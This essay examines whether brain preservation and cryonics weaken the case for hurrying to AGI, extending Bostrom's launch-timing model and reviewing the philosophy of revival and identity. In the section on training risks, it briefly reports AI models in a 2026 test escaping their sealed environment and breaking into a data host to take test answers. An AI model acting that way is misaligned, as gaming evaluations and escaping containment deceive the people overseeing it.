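# Cryonics and brain preservation as a reason not to rush to AGI

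## The argument and what it assumes

Brain preservation means keeping a dying person's brain intact, by cold or chemicals, in the hope that later medicine can restore the person. Cryonics, its best-known form, relies on storage at very low temperature. A few writers have proposed preservation as a reason not to hurry towards AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). They are responding to an argument for speed that starts from the death rate.

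About 170,000 people die every day, or over 60 million a year, most of them from illness. Leaders of AI companies have said that AI may soon prevent most of these deaths. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on X in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in roughly five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within a decade or so. If they are right, the date matters a great deal, because people who die before a cure arrives can't benefit from it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder".

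The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of fast development often make. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them without the operation, so they can sensibly accept a large risk for the chance of many more years. In the simplest case Bostrom works through, launching superintelligence lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

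Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist, replied in August 2026 in the essay *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. He grants that an enormous gamble can look reasonable to people who are certain to die without it, and he proposes to make death less certain. If doctors could preserve people who would die during the wait, and later medicine could revive them, existing people would lose much less by waiting and have less reason to accept a dangerous AGI launch. In Bostrom's comparison, this would give the heart patient the option of being preserved until the surgeons improve.

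The danger he wants to avoid comes from the way developers train AI. Engineers cannot write a goal directly into a modern system. They choose a way of scoring its output, and training keeps whatever raises the score, including behaviour nobody wanted. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI tested two models on finding and exploiting software flaws. The models found an unintended route out of their sealed test environment, guessed that the test answers were on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and broke in to get them. He worries that a far more capable system with the same kind of fault could permanently take control from people, or kill them.

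If a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, the people in storage would be lost too. Preservation has value only in futures where the launch succeeds, which are also the only futures in which hurrying would have saved anyone. In those futures, it offers people who die during a delay a way to reach the same cures, so it can answer the case for speed.

The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, described the essay as "speculative commentary, not a research result". That description is fair, because the essay contains no model or new experiment, and its argument depends on facts about preservation that must come from other people's work.

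### What preservation involves

There are two broad ways to preserve a brain. In cryonics, a team pumps antifreeze chemicals through the blood vessels and then cools the body, or only the head. With enough antifreeze, the water in the tissue turns glassy instead of forming ice, a process called vitrification. The other method, fixation, uses chemicals such as glutaraldehyde to bind the brain's proteins together and lock the tissue in place. Technicians can then store the brain in a preservative liquid, or add antifreeze and cool it.

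Cryonics and brain preservation both begin after legal death, and nobody has ever revived a person from either. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, therefore distinguish preservation from suspended animation. Suspended animation would be a pause that doctors already know how to reverse. It does not exist for people, and when they wrote, cryobiologists could not reversibly preserve even a heart or a brain. Preservation keeps the brain stable in the hope that later technology will be able to repair it. One proposed route to revival is whole brain emulation, which means running a working model of a particular brain on a computer.

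Ordinary medicine gives the bet some support. In certain operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes with memory and personality largely unharmed. Long-term memories therefore do not seem to need continuous activity. According to most neuroscientific accounts, they are stored in the lasting connections between nerve cells and the molecules that govern how signals pass. Very recent memories probably depend on activity that no current method can preserve.

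McKenzie and colleagues call today's procedures "experimental", meaning that they follow the best current theory of memory without any way to confirm that a given person's memories are still there. They consider a preserved person legally dead but perhaps not permanently lost, because the information that made up the person might still be recoverable. They describe the chance of eventual restoration only as "non-negligible". Several of them hold posts at organisations that study or promote preservation, which is a reason to examine the evidence for their optimism closely.

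### Earlier versions

Zeleznikow-Johnston says, correctly, that he was not the first to have this thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, was urging people to sign up for cryonics in 2010. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky describes his years as an accelerationist, before he concluded that making AI safe would take separate and difficult work. The page concedes that people will die because of delay, but argues that a rushed superintelligence would kill the same people. It advises readers who hope for immortality through AI to sign up for brain preservation.

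Yudkowsky had made the same recommendation on Twitter, as Martin Randall noted in a forum post, *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* One of the people Yudkowsky was replying to wanted to live forever and thought AGI offered a small chance of that, but a better one than medicine without AGI. In the discussion under Randall's post, one participant suggested that a society more committed to preserving life might remove some of the conditions that lead researchers to race. Another replied that "I really want to live forever" is "very compatible with racing to AGI". The exchange points to a weakness in the idea, which is that interest in preservation may calm a person's fear of dying, or may be a sign of how strongly that person wants AGI to come soon.

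A commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the paper's reasoning also recommends cryonics if you replace the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that cryonics fails. The gambles differ, however, because someone whose preservation fails was going to die anyway, while a failed AI launch would also kill billions of people who had decades left. Another commenter agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best waiting time for existing people, but added that very few people sign up and that the social obstacles look formidable.

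By June 2026 the point had also appeared in commercial writing. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, an essay paid for by the preservation company Nectome, describes cryonics as a "more wholesome alternative" for those who see superintelligence as the only way to save themselves or the world. The remark is a brief part of a longer case for buying preservation, whereas Zeleznikow-Johnston made the point the centre of an essay and included survey estimates.

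### Who has a reason to listen

How much the reply matters to someone depends on whose interests they count. Someone who holds the person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, human extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the loss of all the people who might have been born later doesn't make it worse. Someone who holds the impersonal view also gives weight to those possible people.

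Someone who gives great weight to future generations already has a reason to wait. Extinction would prevent all those generations from existing, so even a small gain in safety justifies a few years' delay, and preservation barely changes that conclusion. On the person-affecting view, the deaths during a delay weigh far more because the loss of future generations does not outweigh them. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, says this perspective favours speed, since advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die within the century. Self-interest also favours speed, at least for anyone old or ill. Preservation might persuade people who reason in either of these ways to slow down.

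Few people hold either view in pure form. In the thread under Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children to do well and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Other commenters thought the person-affecting view should not guide public decisions at all. Bostrom replied that he would not defend it as the whole of ethics and was working out what follows from one part of a larger view. On that reading, the case for speed is one of several considerations in a typical person's judgement, and preservation could weaken it without settling the others.

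### Four premises

For preservation to justify a slower pace, four things have to be true:

1. Delay costs existing people their lives.
2. Later technology could revive preserved people.
3. Enough people would choose preservation and receive it.
4. The pace of AI development responds to the human cost of delay.

A death counts against delay only if an earlier launch would have gone well and produced treatments in time for that person, so a count of deaths alone does not show that delay is harmful. Weaker AI might also produce many of the cures first, in which case a pause just before superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than the daily total suggests. But even if preservation worked perfectly, people who wait would still grow old and fall ill, and their families would still lose them, perhaps for decades.

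Zeleznikow-Johnston finds it odd to expect superintelligence to give people god-like power over biology yet believe that a well-preserved brain is beyond saving. He thinks that using AI to emulate such a brain would be easier than using it to reverse ageing in a living body. This is a good argument against anyone who expects medicine to become nearly unlimited, but it applies only to brains that kept their information. The quality of preservation today therefore matters more than the power of later medicine, because even a more intelligent doctor cannot recover a memory if decay or a botched procedure has destroyed the structure that held it and left no trace from which to infer it.

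The share of dying people whom preservation would save is the share who choose it multiplied by the chance that it works, so it can be small. Suppose that one dying person in ten chose preservation and that it worked for one in four of them, which is the typical chance that doctors gave in a survey Zeleznikow-Johnston helped to run. Preservation would then save 2.5 per cent of those who die, and a year's delay would mean the loss of about 58.5 million lives instead of 60 million. Even if every dying person received preservation at the same odds, 45 million lives would still be lost.

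The reply also assumes that waiting would make AGI safer. Preservation reduces the harm of a delay, but the benefit of the delay has to come from something else, such as research that makes AI systems more reliable. Some advocates of speed doubt that more time would reduce the danger much. Someone who agrees with them can accept all the claims about preservation and still see little point in waiting.

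How much protection is enough depends on who is choosing. A person deciding what pace of AGI development to favour out of self-interest needs only a decent chance for themselves, and perhaps for the people they love. They can make arrangements now, and it doesn't matter to them whether a few thousand or a few billion others do the same. Someone who cares about all existing people needs protection to reach others too, because their own preservation contract does nothing for the 170,000 people who die each day without one.

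The argument is harder to apply to voters. They could support a slower pace for reasons unrelated to preservation, and many are not drawn to the case for speed. One commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that large numbers of people, religious and secular, are repelled by biological immortality. Preservation offers these people nothing. It could matter to voters who want the cures AGI might bring, provided they see it as a real medical option for their own families and not as a curiosity for the rich.

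Developers can also cite the dying as a reason to press on. Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death mainly drives the heads of the leading companies, who are middle-aged and can expect decades more of ordinary life. He thinks money and power are likelier motives. But "people are dying" sounds much more respectable in public than "we want to control the technology", and he thinks it may be among the most effective arguments against slowing down. A credible alternative for the dying would weaken that justification but not the desire for money or power. Development would then slow only if the people who had accepted the justification, such as legislators, investors or the companies' own staff, had the power to insist on it.

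## How protection against death changes the best launch date

Someone who accepts the case for speed should want a later launch if preservation works. Bostrom's paper has most of the arithmetic needed to work out how much later. He looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. His formula has no term for preservation, but adding one is simple.

### Now or never

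Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) less the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

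(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would drop to 33 per cent.

In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom warned that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The figure is the point where life expectancy stops rising, and this simple case ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people. It also treats a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their fortieth, which few people would agree with.

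Preservation matters for deciding when to launch. If reviving people requires superintelligence, preservation doesn't affect the choice between launching and never launching, because never launching would leave preserved people in storage permanently.

### Choosing a date

In the timing model, each person's yearly chance of dying, or mortality hazard, is m0 = 1/40 (2.5 per cent) before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p0, and safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is p0 e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

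The expected remaining years of life, if launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live while waiting. The rest is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Waiting lowers the chance of being alive and raises the chance of success. Expected life is longest at

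t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

and if this comes out at zero or below, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. During a year's wait, about 2.5 per cent of people die and miss whatever a successful launch would have given them, but the launch becomes safer for everyone still alive. While the risk is high, the benefit of lower risk outweighs the loss from these deaths. The two balance when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years, because the risk takes that long to fall to the same level.

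The best waits are longest when progress is fairly slow. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of it a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and the best choice is to launch immediately. If research removes 90 per cent a year, the risk falls so quickly that the best wait is only 1.7 years. A reader who recalculated Bostrom's table of waiting times found a misprint. For a 95 per cent initial risk and 1 per cent progress a year, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years, but the table has 14.3.

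Other readers objected that 1,400 years was an arbitrary number, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. In the 20 per cent example, replacing it with unlimited life after launch would shorten the best wait only from eight months to five. But if success gave people an average of only 100 more years, the best wait would be 5.2 years, so anyone who expects modest medical gains from superintelligence already has a reason to be patient.

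### Adding preservation

The extension that follows is not Bostrom's. It adds a protection level, q, which is the chance that someone who dies before launch goes into storage, stays safe there and returns to life after a successful launch. Expected years of life become

E_q(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + [e^(−m0 t) + q(1 − e^(−m0 t))] × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

and the best date satisfies

(1 − q)m0 − m1 = p0 e^(−rt) × [(1 − q)(m0 + r) + q r e^(m0 t)]

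When q is zero, the formula reduces to Bostrom's result. It assumes that preserved people are revived at launch and get the same 1,400 years as everyone else. It also assumes that nobody in storage is lost over time, that a failed launch destroys the people in storage along with the living, and that years spent in storage have neither positive nor negative value.

Protection lengthens the best wait in two ways. Each year of delay costs fewer lives, and the people who die during it still benefit from a safer launch. These are the results for a 20 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent progress a year:

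| Protection level (q) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 1% | 9 months | 18.5% |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 17.0% |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 14.3% |
| 40% | 5.4 years | 11.3% |
| 50% | 7.4 years | 9.2% |
| 90% | 30 years | 0.8% |

A protection level of 25 per cent matches the doctors' typical estimate in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey. At that level, the best delay is more than four times as long as with no protection, and the risk of catastrophe at launch is about four percentage points lower. But the doctors' estimate doesn't account for how many people would choose preservation. If only one dying person in ten did, q for society as a whole would be 2.5 per cent, and the best delay would be just under 11 months, less than three months longer than with no protection.

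A person with a preservation contract can use their own odds of revival. In *We Don't Have To Die*, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that someone frozen at the time had at least a 5 per cent chance of revival. With q at 5 per cent, an average person's best delay is about 13 months.

The best dates look precise, but launching at a different date may change life expectancy very little. Someone with 25 per cent protection can expect 1,134 more years if launch comes at their best date, after 3.2 years, and 1,126 if it comes after eight months, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Preservation at this level therefore gives a self-interested person only a weak reason to prefer a later launch.

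Even a little concern for future generations can delay the best launch date more than a protection level of 50 per cent does, and it requires no new technology. The reader who found the misprint also worked out how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the same 20 per cent example, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and those people would still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

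Preservation also makes little difference to the best launch date for people who think the danger is small or doubt that research reduces it. With an initial risk of 5 per cent and the same rate of progress, launching at once remains best until q passes about 75 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk that research cuts by only 1 per cent a year, it remains best until q passes 86 per cent. If waiting brings no safety progress, the threshold is 96 per cent.

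### People with little time left

The average person in these examples has 40 years to live, and most such people would survive a delay of a few years without any help. The old and the ill have the most to gain from a quick launch. For them, the level of protection at which a delay first becomes worthwhile is

q = 1 − (m1 + p0 r) / (m0 (1 − p0))

For someone with an average of ten years left, the annual death rate m0 is 10 per cent, and delaying the launch is worthwhile only if q exceeds about 73 per cent. The threshold is 46 per cent for someone with 20 years left and 86 per cent for someone with five. A young adult with 60 years left would want to wait four years even without preservation.

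With 25 per cent protection, the person with ten years left has a 7.5 per cent chance of dying during a one-year wait and being lost for good, while research in that year lowers the risk of catastrophe by only about two percentage points. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile only if the person trusted preservation much more than the surveyed doctors did.

Past the threshold, though, the best delay grows quickly. For the same person, it is 1.7 years at 75 per cent protection and nearly nine years at 80 per cent. Someone who is likely to spend the wait in storage, and likely to be revived, has little reason to want an earlier launch. Moderate improvements in preservation would therefore barely change the best launch date for the sickest people until preservation became very reliable, after which they would change it a lot.

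This matters for policy as well as private choices. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that many accounts of social welfare give extra weight to the worst-off. The old, the sick and the poor tend to have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safe one, so giving their interests more weight makes the best date earlier. These same people would have to be persuaded to choose preservation, and they are the hardest to persuade.

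### Impatience and better years

The calculations so far treat a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes, but many people would rather have good things sooner, even if they were certain to live to enjoy them later. Economists model this preference with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a good year that begins a decade from now counts for about three-quarters as much as one that begins today.

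*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on a 1985 model by the economist Olivier Blanchard, in which a constant risk of dying makes people discount the future exponentially even if they have no other source of impatience. Preservation can reduce the part of the discount that comes from the risk of death, since a preserved person may still get the years they would otherwise have lost, but it can't reduce the part that comes from simply preferring the present.

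Discounting alone makes Bostrom's best launch date later, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring. In the 20 per cent example, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. The effect reverses if life after launch is also much better than life now, because waiting delays the improvement and discounting makes later benefits worth less. When Bostrom makes each year after launch worth twice as much as a year before it and keeps the 3 per cent rate, the best choice in the example is to launch immediately.

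Adding preservation to that version of the model gives much shorter delays than the table above. Launching at once remains best until q reaches about 38 per cent. At 50 per cent the best delay is ten months, compared with 7.4 years in the simpler model, and at 90 per cent it is 3.9 years instead of 30. Even with perfect preservation, which would save everyone who died while waiting, the best delay is only 4.8 years. By then the remaining risk is about 12 per cent, and further safety progress isn't worth waiting longer for someone this impatient.

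Bostrom did not model preservation, but he came close in a section on "shifting mortality rates". He asks what would happen if the death rate before launch fell all the way to 1/1,400 a year, the same level he expects after a successful launch. For this he uses a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. In one scenario such a system exists today. Research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. People also value extra years less as their lives get longer, and a year after launch counts for twice as much as a year before it. The best pauses in that scenario are:

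| Initial risk | Today's death rate, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1/1,400, 3% discounting | Death rate of 1/1,400, 1.5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, nearly abolishing death doesn't change how long the pause should last when the initial risk is 20 per cent. At higher risks the pause lengthens more, but overall "not dramatically so", according to Bostrom. His reasons are that most of the safety gains come early in the pause, so extending it adds less, and that impatience becomes the main reason not to wait when hardly anyone is dying. Halving the discount rate therefore allows much longer pauses.

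These figures are close to an upper limit on what preservation could achieve in the same model, because a person whose death rate has fallen to 1/1,400 lives through the wait, while a preserved person misses those years and might not be revived.

Bostrom adds that a fall in mortality could affect the best launch date before it happened. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years' time, since most of them could expect to be alive and the wait would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years does now. The same reasoning applies to preservation. A healthy 40-year-old needs only good grounds to expect a reliable procedure before they die, but that expectation doesn't help people who are dying this year.

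### What Bostrom says about cryonics

Zeleznikow-Johnston complains in a footnote that Bostrom "neglects to analyse these scenarios, labeling them 'arcane'", although Bostrom has written about brain preservation and mind uploading elsewhere. The complaint is half right, since Bostrom's paper does not analyse preservation. Commenters also noticed the gap.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out cryonics and brain preservation, but it does not call them arcane. The "arcane" subjects it sets aside are anthropics (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence), simulation theory, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology, unusual decision theories, digital minds with moral status, infinite ethics "and whatnot". The closest of these is digital minds, since a person revived by whole brain emulation would be one. Bostrom mentions mind uploading separately, as a "more radical"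 possibility that could lengthen lives well beyond 1,400 years and that the argument does not need.

Bostrom later discussed cryonics in the comments on his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He agreed that progress in cryonics would make the best launch date later for existing people. He thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods were good enough to preserve people, and had been for decades. He also noted that few people sign up, and mentioned that the interruption to their social lives puts people off.

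Bostrom thought longevity medicine would be a better way to lengthen the wait. Persuading people to use it would be easier, but expensive treatments might not reach enough people worldwide to matter, and technical progress has been slow. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. If so, any pause should come as late as possible, after these weaker systems have had time to contribute.

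The formula gives longevity medicine no special advantage. Halving the death rate in the 20 per cent example produces a best delay of 6.6 years, slightly less than the 7.4 years that 50 per cent protection gives. In both cases half as many people are lost in the first year. Longevity medicine's advantages are that people want it and that those who receive it live through the wait. The undiscounted model gives those extra years almost no weight, because they are few compared with the 1,400 years of life after launch.

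### A stake in the launch

Preserved people would not survive a launch that killed everyone else. Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might leave some people alive, but even then preserved people would be poorly placed to survive, since they can't flee, bargain or look after themselves.

This dependence gives preserved people an interest in safety that they would not otherwise have. A selfish person who expects to die next month, with no hope of revival, has nothing to gain from a careful launch five years from now. If that person has a preservation contract, their chance of living again depends on the launch going well, so they should want the people in charge to take their time.

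Somebody else would have to act on that interest, because people in storage cannot vote or complain. With 90 per cent protection, the best delay in the 20 per cent example is 30 years. If decision-makers recalculated each year and counted only the people then alive, they would launch after about 24 years, at a risk of 1.7 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent. By then a large share of the original population would be in storage and would bear the extra risk.

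### Delay without abandonment

The case for waiting is weaker if the delay becomes permanent. If only superintelligence can revive preserved people, then preservation will save no one if superintelligence is never built. Someone who relies on preservation should therefore favour a slower launch but oppose a permanent ban.

When protection is nearly perfect, with q above about 97 per cent, the formula has no best launch date, because another year of waiting always adds a little to expected life. A planner who followed it literally would therefore never launch. That is much worse than launching at any date, because people would never gain the 1,400 years.

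Bostrom worries that something similar could happen in practice, with a brief moratorium hardening into a permanent ban. If the people who control the launch are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to put it off. In his model, the remaining wait gets shorter with each new calculation as long as safety keeps improving, because the risk is lower by then. One commenter had thought that each calculation would call for the same delay again. The danger is that institutions will stop doing the calculation, or stop making safety progress while the pause continues.

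The argument for waiting would be stronger if ordinary science could eventually revive people without superintelligence. Suppose it gave everyone who died a 25 per cent chance of returning to a 1,400-year life. Never launching would then give people an expected 390 years of life instead of 40, and an immediate launch would raise life expectancy only if its risk were below 72 per cent, rather than 97 per cent. But human researchers would have to cure ageing as well as repair preserved brains, and people who expect that much from ordinary medicine already have less reason to want superintelligence quickly.

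### The cost of a long wait in storage

The formula assumes that anyone who enters storage safely will remain preserved until launch. Hanson thought organisational failure was the biggest risk to customers, because a company might mismanage them or go bankrupt and let them thaw. Such losses build up over time, so they matter most to people who would otherwise accept the longest delays.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the people in storage are lost each year, and let q now mean only the chance that preservation would work without such losses. In the 20 per cent example, these losses shorten the best delay from 3.2 years to 3.1 at 25 per cent protection, from 7.4 to 6.7 at 50 per cent, and from 30 to about 16 at 90 per cent. A plan to wait for decades therefore needs organisations that will last that long, though imperfect storage matters little for a short pause.

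Mass uptake could lower each person's chance of revival. Hanson was writing about a practice with a few thousand customers. If billions of people used it, he thought there would be a real question whether the future would be "willing, able, and allowed" to revive them all. Multiplying today's odds by a much larger number of customers could therefore overstate how many would be revived.

Social collapse threatens both living and preserved people. Hanson considered it an unlikely way for cryonics to fail. Bostrom gave it more weight in the forum discussion, pointing out that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. Brains that thawed because the coolant supply was cut off would be lost even if survivors rebuilt society. Bostrom thought existing people would have good reason to favour a much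 slower and more cautious pace if they could become "both individually and collectively safe". Preservation could help with individual safety, but collective safety would still depend on the world staying peaceful and organised throughout the wait.

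## Whether revival would count as survival and be worth having

The calculations above give a revived person the same 1,400 years as someone who never died. They assume that the person who wakes is the one who went into storage, and that their life is as good as anyone else's after AGI. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Anyone who doubts either one should value preservation less than the technical odds of revival alone would suggest.

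### Repairing a brain or copying it

Future doctors might bring someone back by repairing the original brain and restarting it, in the old body or a new one. Or they might read the brain's structure and emulate it on a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a form of emulation that many expect to come first. Technicians would slice a frozen brain into layers, destroying it in the process, then record the nerve cells and connections in each layer and load the result into a simulation.

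The preservation method affects whether it would be easier to revive the original brain or to emulate it. According to McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, reversing the damage done by today's antifreeze methods would be a major challenge, and so would reversing the chemical changes that fixation causes. But fixation keeps the brain's structure in excellent condition, and an emulation needs only a readable structure. Fixation therefore suits people who would be content with emulation better than people who want their own brain back.

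An emulation is worth little to the person it copies unless it is conscious. Chalmers thinks it would be, and asks us to imagine replacing a brain's cells one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the cells did. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they are conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single cell would have ended it. If it faded, at some stage the person would have lost, say, all experience of sound while sincerely insisting that nothing was missing. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would last throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a brain cell does. People who think consciousness is essentially biological reject the conclusion.

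Even a conscious emulation of you might be somebody else. Chalmers points out that an exact twin would have the same kind of experiences as you, but that you would still be dead if someone killed you and spared the twin.

### What has to continue

On biological views, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On psychological views, survival depends on memories and other mental states continuing, each caused by earlier ones. On closest-continuer views, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether survival in the strict sense is what people should care about, or whether it is enough that their memories and character carry over.

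| View | Repair of the original brain | Emulation that destroys the original |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Survival, if enough of the brain or body remains | Death |
| Psychological | Survival, if memories and character return | Probably survival, if the emulation is conscious |
| Closest continuer | Survival | Survival, if nothing else continues the person better |
| What carries over matters most | About as good as survival, if enough returns | About as good as survival, if it is conscious and enough returns |

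Repair is the safer choice on all four views, but it is still open to dispute. Some people in the field believe identity requires the whole body, so preserving only the head would not satisfy them. If repair meant replacing most of the brain's material, a biological theorist might also reasonably ask whether the result was the same person or a replica.

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues against the idea that a person could move to a computer. If technicians could copy your mind to one computer, they could copy it to two. The two resulting people could not both be you, since they would be distinct from each other, and nothing would make one of them you rather than the other. Making a single copy involves the same procedure, so Olson doubts that it could move you either. Defenders usually reply that you survive as long as there is only one copy. On that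 view, however, your survival depends on whether somebody makes a second copy elsewhere, and a harmless scan of your living brain, followed by an upload, would end your existence.

Olson also imagines two societies with the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to make a replica it can question about his philosophy, to spare Wittgenstein himself the questioning. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing, so there would be no difference between reviving him and making a copy.

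These puzzles also arise for a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new atoms, and Olson regards them as symptoms of a deeper problem. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends uploading with a similar comparison, arguing that it raises no harder questions of identity than the bodily transfer cases philosophers already discuss. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload him.

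Parfit's approach avoids the puzzle about two copies, because both could carry over what matters even if neither was strictly you. *Beyond Memory*, an essay by a supporter of preservation, builds on this approach, but it may make survival look less important. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who loosen the idea of identity enough to make uploading possible must explain why they should still want to survive that way. The economist Bryan Caplan made a blunter version of this complaint on Econlib, after Robin Hanson told him that it all depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why Hanson didn't save himself the trouble of cryonics by identifying with his writings. This objection works against someone who thinks identity is a free choice, but most psychological theorists think it is determined by a person's memories and character, which books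 don't have.

Zeleznikow-Johnston's view is close to the psychological one. The podcast episode *To sidestep death, preserve your connectome, with Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston* says one of the main ideas of his book is that you continue to exist as long as your connectome (the full map of connections between your brain cells) does. His answer to the case for speed is therefore most persuasive to people who already think that a copy of the right structure would be them.

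It is also unclear whether people in storage are dead. American model legislation defines death as an irreversible loss of function. The philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes point out in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that, under this definition, whether a preserved person is dead today would depend on what technology can do centuries from now. Many advocates say instead that people die only when the information in their brains is beyond recovery. Buben and Stokes find the puzzle interesting but admit that it shouldn't affect anyone's decision: "We'd also choose survival, metaphysics be damned." It doesn't affect the launch model either, because the model requires only that the person comes back.

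### Counting the doubts

A person can include these doubts in the protection level by multiplying q by their confidence that whoever wakes would be them, or would matter to them as much.

Suppose someone gives preservation a 25 per cent chance of working, and four-fifths of that chance depends on emulation. If they are certain that an emulation would be a different person, their protection level is only 5 per cent. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent initial risk, their best delay drops from 3.2 years to about 13 months, and better scanning and faster computers would not raise their protection level. If they instead think there is a one in four chance that emulation counts as survival, their protection level is 10 per cent and their best delay is 1.6 years.

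Revival could also be partial. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) counts cryonics as successful only if a significant portion of the person's memories and psychological traits returns. In *Imperfect Restoration*, the Cryonics Society argues that revival would be worthwhile even if some of the person's identity could not be recovered. On a psychological view, that may be right for moderate losses. But a person who woke without any memory of their family would have much less of what they hoped to save, and a single probability of "revival" does not distinguish between these outcomes.

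### A bet with little to lose

Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who first seriously proposed cryonics, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". If preservation fails, you are dead, as you would have been anyway, and if it succeeds, you may gain a great deal. In *Cryoethics* (2009), the bioethicist David Shaw compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God requires little sacrifice and may bring eternal happiness. At the time, the largest cryonics company charged at least $80,000 for its cheaper option, and most customers paid through life insurance. Shaw thought that even a slim chance of a much longer life was worth the price.

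The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, argues that this bet carries some risk even if the fee is ignored. In game theory, a choice is weakly dominant if it never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. Preservation is not weakly dominant, because a person might wake into a life that was permanently not worth living and be unable to end it. Future researchers might keep revived people alive for painful experiments. Or a company might run an uploaded mind at 10,000 times normal speed in a tedious virtual world that its residents are not allowed to leave, so that fifty years would feel like 500,000. Ettinger had assumed that anyone who disliked the future could kill themselves or return to the freezer, but in Story's examples they could do neither.

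This defeats the claim that preservation carries no risk, but the argument about AGI never depended on that claim. People who would accept a 20 per cent chance of human extinction in exchange for a longer life are already willing to take risks. They need to know how good revival would be on average, compared with the life of someone still alive when AGI is launched. That comparison gives another number by which to multiply q.

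Suppose one revival in 20 went as badly as the others went well. The average revival would then be worth 90 per cent as much as a good one, and the best delay for someone with 25 per cent protection would fall from 3.2 years to 2.9. If the bad revivals were ten times as bad as the good ones were good, the delay would fall to 1.7 years. If they were 19 times as bad, revival would have no value on average, and if they were any worse, the person should refuse preservation.

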